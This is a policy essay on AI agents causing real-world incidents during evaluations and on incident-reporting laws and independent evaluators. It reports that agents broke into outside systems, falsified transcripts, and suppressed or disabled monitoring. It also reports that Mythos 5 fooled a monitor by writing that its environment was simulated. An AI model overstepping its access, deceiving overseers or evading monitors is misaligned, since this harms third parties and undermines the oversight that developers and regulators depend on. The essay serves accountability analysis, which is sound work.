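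California has got further, though it too complains about OpenAI's answers. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company and then sued it on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

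The complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures are right, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the cases it had mentioned to investigators. Many of the others may have been minor, and OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. But without a description of each incident, outsiders cannot tell how serious the unreported ones were.

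California also alleges that an agent escaped again on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the problem within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in. If that is true, it raises doubts about the remedies OpenAI described in August, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess.

No court has tested these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office. OpenAI also defended itself by citing the "separate independent report" on the breach, which it said it had commissioned and published, although METR and Redwood published the report themselves and took no fee. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the court could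 order OpenAI to produce its records of the decision on June 27.

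## Anthropic and other AI developers: self-started reviews and resident evaluators

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic, which also tests how well its Claude models can hack, to check its own records. On July 23, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It contacted the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

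### Three intrusions nobody had noticed

Irregular, a partner company, had built all the tests involved. Claude had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and got into a database.
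- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records, since a company that never does so has nothing awkward to disclose. The two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. OpenAI was less able to keep quiet because Hugging Face was already investigating.

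But Anthropic had held the evidence for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and a one-day search found all three, so the search was not hard enough to explain the delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It had worked hard on security that spring but had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it might not have looked until much later.

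### A fourth intrusion and a revised account

The July search was also incomplete. The AI agents Anthropic relied on to carry it out missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The missing transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

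Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

That is reassuring, though it depends on one AI model judging another. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic checked whether one of its existing monitors, also based on Claude, would have caught the Mythos 5 intrusion. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The big scan did find the Mythos 5 intrusion again, so it could detect at least some such cases, but the people who designed it already knew what that intrusion looked like.

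The assessment also changed the story in three ways, each of which made the incidents look worse:

- In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or conduct. It said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.
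- In July, Anthropic drew some optimism from the research model, which had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. When researchers re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original result may have been luck.
- In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of data. The later summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

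An account a company writes within a week will contain mistakes, and Anthropic had described this one as its current understanding and later corrected it in public. But outsiders could hardly have made these corrections, because Anthropic held the transcripts and has released only the one from Mythos 5. It said it was withholding the others to protect the organisations affected.

### Visa forms, a police tip and Australian health data

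The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a further incident on August 4. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests, for which it had deliberately been given internet access. Anthropic's August post describes the incident briefly but does not date the test. Because the institute both ran the test and disclosed the incident, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to report it.

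Anthropic then searched for less serious cases, in which its models had used real websites in ways it did not intend. It published the results on October 9. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When it could not use the copy, it found the real form online and submitted that instead.

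Anthropic's models sent the US State Department 20 visa applications. Officials did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue*. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) appears to place them all in 2026.

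Anthropic discovered these cases in late September and told the State Department on October 8, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. Anthropic's report the next day did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said some of them had asked not to be named, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The public learned which department had received the visa forms because its officials confirmed it.

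On July 18, another model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police announced it on the morning of October 9, hours before Anthropic published its report.

OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government about a more serious case. On June 19, one of its agents, which was researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past runs that the company started after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told Services Australia, the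 agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, by emailing an address meant for public tips. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on September 24, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

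OpenAI also changed its account of what the agent had taken. In the email, it told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in its later public statement, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the agency had to decide how urgently to respond based on the milder account.

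| Incident | Found by | Time until discovery | Time until those affected were told | First to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude intrusions | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days, with one organisation still out of reach | Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | Anthropic | About 7 months | – | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | UK AI Security Institute |
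| Visa forms | Anthropic | 4 to 13 months for the earliest, depending on the account | 1 to 2 weeks | State Department officials, who identified the agency |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | Philadelphia police |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Australia's prime minister |

In the cases with known dates, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have shortened only the smaller part of the delay.

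Outsiders can occasionally detect an incident. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research lab, detected a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that appeared to be connected with OpenAI. But like Hugging Face's investigators, such outsiders cannot see the developer's own records.

### Who sets the terms of standing access

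An evaluator who works inside a company might notice an incident in its records without waiting for an invitation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally.

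OpenAI agrees on a scope with each assessor, so it has a say in what they examine. METR's broader access at Anthropic should make it easier to find problems that nobody had thought to list. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The company also gave METR fairly generous terms in their separate agreement about the four intrusions. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR, and having that permission in writing could matter a great deal to them after the dismissals at OpenAI.

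Anthropic can require narrow redactions before METR publishes its reports, but it cannot veto the reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication, though they otherwise publish independently. How much either company can withhold depends on who decides what counts as narrow or confidential.

METR has accepted much looser limits on redaction before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, each company could remove any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details without readers being told. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

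Developers have little financial leverage over METR, which relies on donations and accepts nothing from them except free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Payment could give developers more leverage over Goodfire, a commercial business.

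METR depends on companies to give it access. Its website lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, much of which would be impossible without the company's cooperation.

Any company in the pilot could withdraw partway through, for any reason. The agreement about the four intrusions lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR all the time METR needs. The standing arrangements are also voluntary, so either company can presumably end them. Bank examiners are different in this respect, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

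Even temporary access can help with incidents that nobody notices. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, it described a similar exercise at OpenAI that it ran with Redwood Research. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. If an agent exploited one, the company might not know there was anything to report.

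### METR's estimate of faster AI research

METR's most ambitious work at Anthropic, published on November 5, assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which could cause dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project started before METR's staff became resident evaluators and was separate from that arrangement. The project therefore shows what deep access can achieve but does not test the promise of narrow redactions.

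Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

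Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 on the company's own index of test scores because its access let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Access also let METR see how weak some of the more dramatic evidence was. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but they had given the question little thought, and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

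Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to the summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but admitted that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

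That is a serious limitation, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. For example, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this finding. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this finding.

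McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument for secrecy is stronger than most, because a company can publish a security flaw once it has fixed it, but a method for speeding up research stays useful to rivals. However, the argument doesn't apply to letting a second group of outsiders examine the evidence in confidence.

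### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about the subject in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company had written that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

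METR's estimate of a doubling does not prove this on its own. The estimate describes October, while the risk report covers events up to July 15, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also measures how fast models improve, not how fast researchers work. The criticism therefore rests largely on material the public cannot see, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Outsiders can tell that METR thought the report was too mild, but not by how much.

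METR had criticised Anthropic before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and publicly assessing Anthropic's redactions. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of its February risk report. Anthropic planned to revise that report, and in May METR (2026) released its reviews from before and after the planned changes so that readers could compare them. Repeated access has evidently not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public, although outsiders cannot know whether that access has softened other criticisms.

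The speed of research matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have hastened this announcement, but McCandlish had already promised that Anthropic would explain where it stood, and the policy left the decision to the company.

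## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

Anthropic decided for itself when it had crossed its threshold for faster research. Developers also make the first judgement under laws that require them to report incidents, because officials rarely know about an event until someone describes it. California passed the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025. It took effect in January 2026, about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

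### What California requires

The law applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes them report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
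- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

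Under the rule on stolen weights, a developer has to report a theft only if someone was hurt, even if a foreign government copied its most dangerous model. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which also covers thefts that cause loss of property.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

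Under SB 53, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns that the incident was worse may amend its report but does not have to. The federal form that Cruise filled in required more detail, and Cruise still left out the dragging. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A report as incomplete as Cruise's might break that rule, but only if the missing part concerned catastrophic risk.

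Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may see these summaries.

The law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, so the public cannot obtain them. Cal OES or the attorney general may share the reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. From 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out companies' names.

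California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces this penalty. Frontier developers with less revenue have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The law keeps reports confidential but offers no leniency to developers that report, whereas pilots who report to NASA also get some protection from punishment.

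### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) listed cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of incidents companies would have to report. The Hugging Face breach was both, but it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published soon after OpenAI's announcement, applies the definition to the breach. Three of the four kinds of incident don't apply because they require actual harm, and the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. The paper divides the remaining kind, deception, into three tests.

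Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this. A month later, the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The definition does not clearly require the deception to succeed, so it may apply even if the agents never fooled OpenAI's monitors.

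**Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour?** It probably did, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking within a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** They considered this the hardest test to meet. More capable models are generally more dangerous, and a breach with no injuries and limited losses is far less serious than mass casualties. But one could reasonably argue that the breach met the test, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and this breach involved both. The test is hard to apply because the law does not specify how much an event must raise the risk of a disaster, or compared with what.

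State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the public learned about the falsified transcripts, but Cal OES kept its position in a later statement to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

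Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires a developer to know too much in advance. It may take an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or an event revealed a new danger. They argue that reports should provide the information needed to answer such questions, so the law should not make the answers a condition of reporting.

Another autumn event seems closer to the definition. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were subverting monitoring outside a hacking test, though the event might still not meet the catastrophic risk requirement. The public cannot see any report OpenAI may have filed with Cal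 OES, and outsiders cannot tell whether other developers are reporting what they should. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, so they have the same gap.

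The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which many large developers have signed, sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

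| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to decide if an event qualifies | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Holder of the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
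| Other possible readers | Governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government | Other government bodies | – | National authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figures for the Illinois fines come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, and those for the New York fines come from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In Europe, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

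The European code also fits a breach like the one at Hugging Face better, because it lists cyberattacks as a separate category. A developer would not have to show that its model had deceived it or that anyone was hurt. But the Act's duties fall on companies that offer models in the EU, so how they apply to a model still in testing is less certain.

The reporting period starts earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer decides that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot wait until it has finished investigating.

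The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline could matter a great deal if the definition were broader. On July 4 and 5, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of some shared software. If the law had required OpenAI to report this, the report would have been due by July 8 under the 72-hour deadline, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and by July 20 under the 15-day deadline, a week after the attack ended. Under the present definition, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the discovery at all.

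Like California, New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law. New York's first yearly summary is not due until 2028. The office that receives the reports can largely decide which other government bodies see them, but it must consider sending them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports directly, which makes enforcement easier but may also make developers more guarded about what they write, as lawyers are after a cyberattack.

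All three states require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use. In New York, the summaries are currently due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Arnold and Llerena think some states have made it too hard to share such summaries. They argue that a warning about national security would be of little use if it stayed in a state agency in Illinois.

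If an equivalent federal rule is adopted, California and New York can let developers follow it instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of any incident report, but California would not have to require one. California's officials could therefore know less about incidents than they do now if the federal rule is weakly enforced.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each way it has not. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

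It is less clear who will see the full report. Skadden says the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the emergency agency and attorney general. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer need only publish a high-level summary and give officials the report on request. If Crowell is right, outsiders may have very little to check.

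Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses its auditor. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the factories whether or not they owned shares in them. An auditor could also confirm that an AI company had obeyed the law without criticising it for not disclosing a breach like the Hugging Face one, since the law may not require companies to report such a breach.

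According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits, but the final law does not require them.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known accusations that a company has broken SB 53 concern published safety policies, not incident reports. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

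In September the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's May framework committed it to giving each new model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these levels.

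OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess. If the group is right, OpenAI skipped a step it had voluntarily promised to take.

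Anyone can check this accusation by comparing OpenAI's framework with the documents it published for each model, much as anyone can look for overdue results on ClinicalTrials.gov. But if a developer fails to file an incident report, or files a misleading one, only officials are likely to find out, and they may have nothing to compare it with.

News organisations reported that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach for public nuisance and unfair competition, under laws not written for AI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. A court would have to find 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for one unreported incident under SB 53. But the state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost the company far more.

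The state had to investigate because SB 53 gave it so little information. When Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on October 1, his office said it had additional questions about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By early August, 15 attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Such a demand covers the original logs and messages, whereas SB 53 would have produced only a short statement even if the breach had qualified for reporting.

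### Proposals to widen the duty

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It had also lobbied against SB 53, saying it preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported SB 53.

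The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted California's AI law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

This would cover Hugging Face, the Australian Medicare portal and probably most of the Claude intrusions, but not the false murder tip or the visa applications, which did not involve breaching anyone's security. It would probably also miss the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June, when agents were misusing the company's own systems. In that case, officials would have learned about the danger only after it affected someone outside the company.

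Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend broader rules. In November they published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which they had prepared with outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several proposals that would affect incident reporting:

- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones.
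- The state would license auditors, and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence.
- The state would consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers no longer hired them.
- Contractors and former employees would get the same whistleblower protection as current staff.

Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, after which Cal OES would have to investigate.

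The evidence from Gujarat supports having the state assign auditors, though the experiment also included fixed pay and independent re-measurement. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so they can keep working with them. State assignment would reduce this pressure if developers also had to give the assigned auditor full access.

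The proposal to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to former employees has another gap, because it would not by itself protect staff who speak to an outside evaluator such as METR. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents only when they take serious concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company.

The legislature, which returns on December 7, must pass these changes for them to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Anthropic welcomed the report's focus on independent evaluation but did not commit, in its published reaction, to supporting the new reporting deadline.

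Some politicians would prefer Congress to act. Ro Khanna, one of the California House members who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition because federal regulation would work better. OpenAI also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards, and hopes for one in early 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and President Trump has tried to stop states from passing their own.

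### Cost, security and discouraged testing

Industry groups opposed even the narrow version of SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that developers would have to spend time and money preparing for "hypothetical risks" instead of addressing actual harm. This objection is less convincing now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how risks that were once hypothetical, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, have since happened.

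A broader duty would still add work for developers, but short reports need not take much time. If each took 20 hours of staff time, reporting 80 incidents, about the number that OpenAI allegedly mentioned to California's investigators, would take 1,600 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Investigating every incident thoroughly would take far longer. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the demanding requirements for the most serious incidents. They would also let a developer that is still trying to contain an incident submit a simple notice first and a full report later.

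More reports would also create more work for the state. An office that received hundreds of minor reports might overlook a serious one, as the FAA overlooked its own records of close calls near Washington. Arnold and Llerena accept that agencies would need more staff and expertise, and probably help from outside auditors. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition as they learn which incidents are worth reporting.

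The case for secrecy is strongest while a weakness can still be exploited. California's legislators exempted reports from public-records law on the grounds that publication could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. But this does not justify keeping every report secret permanently, since most weaknesses can be fixed. Arnold and Llerena agree that governments need clear confidentiality rules, but they point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it in public.

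SB 53 already contains a more balanced rule for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may remove sensitive information, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. The legislature could apply the same rule to incident reports once the immediate danger has passed. But the developer would still hold the original, so outsiders would have to trust the developer not to alter it.

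The most difficult objection is that a duty to report problems may discourage companies from looking for them, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing predicts. California's internal-use summaries are vulnerable to this because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without specifying how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules like this reward developers for fewer or weaker assessments. They recommend minimum standards for assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they are not punished for finding problems.

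The same problem could affect incident reports. Anthropic found its intrusions by voluntarily searching its own records, and a developer that feared a fine might decide not to search. OpenAI's proposal to make developers monitor their models would help, provided the law set a standard for the monitoring and someone outside the company checked it.

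## Proposals for an independent holder and investigator of AI incident reports

Even if California widens SB 53, developers will still write their own incident reports and keep the logs behind them. Several proposals would give outsiders more control over these records: an exchange run by the technology industry, a federal investigator, reporting channels for outsiders and staff, and a public log that exposes missing or altered reports. For each, it matters who keeps the originals, who can read them, what someone gains by reporting, and what stops a developer from omitting an incident.

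### An exchange run by the industry

On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, invited comments on a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from AI security incidents and near misses without assigning blame. The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies formed a week earlier. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

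Members would report any incident in which an AI system entered another organisation's system without authorisation or breached confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and cases where an AI system kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Under the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report an incident even if the model believed its target was simulated. This definition covers the Hugging Face breach and all four Claude intrusions, and it does not require proof that a model deceived its developer or that anyone was hurt.

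| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
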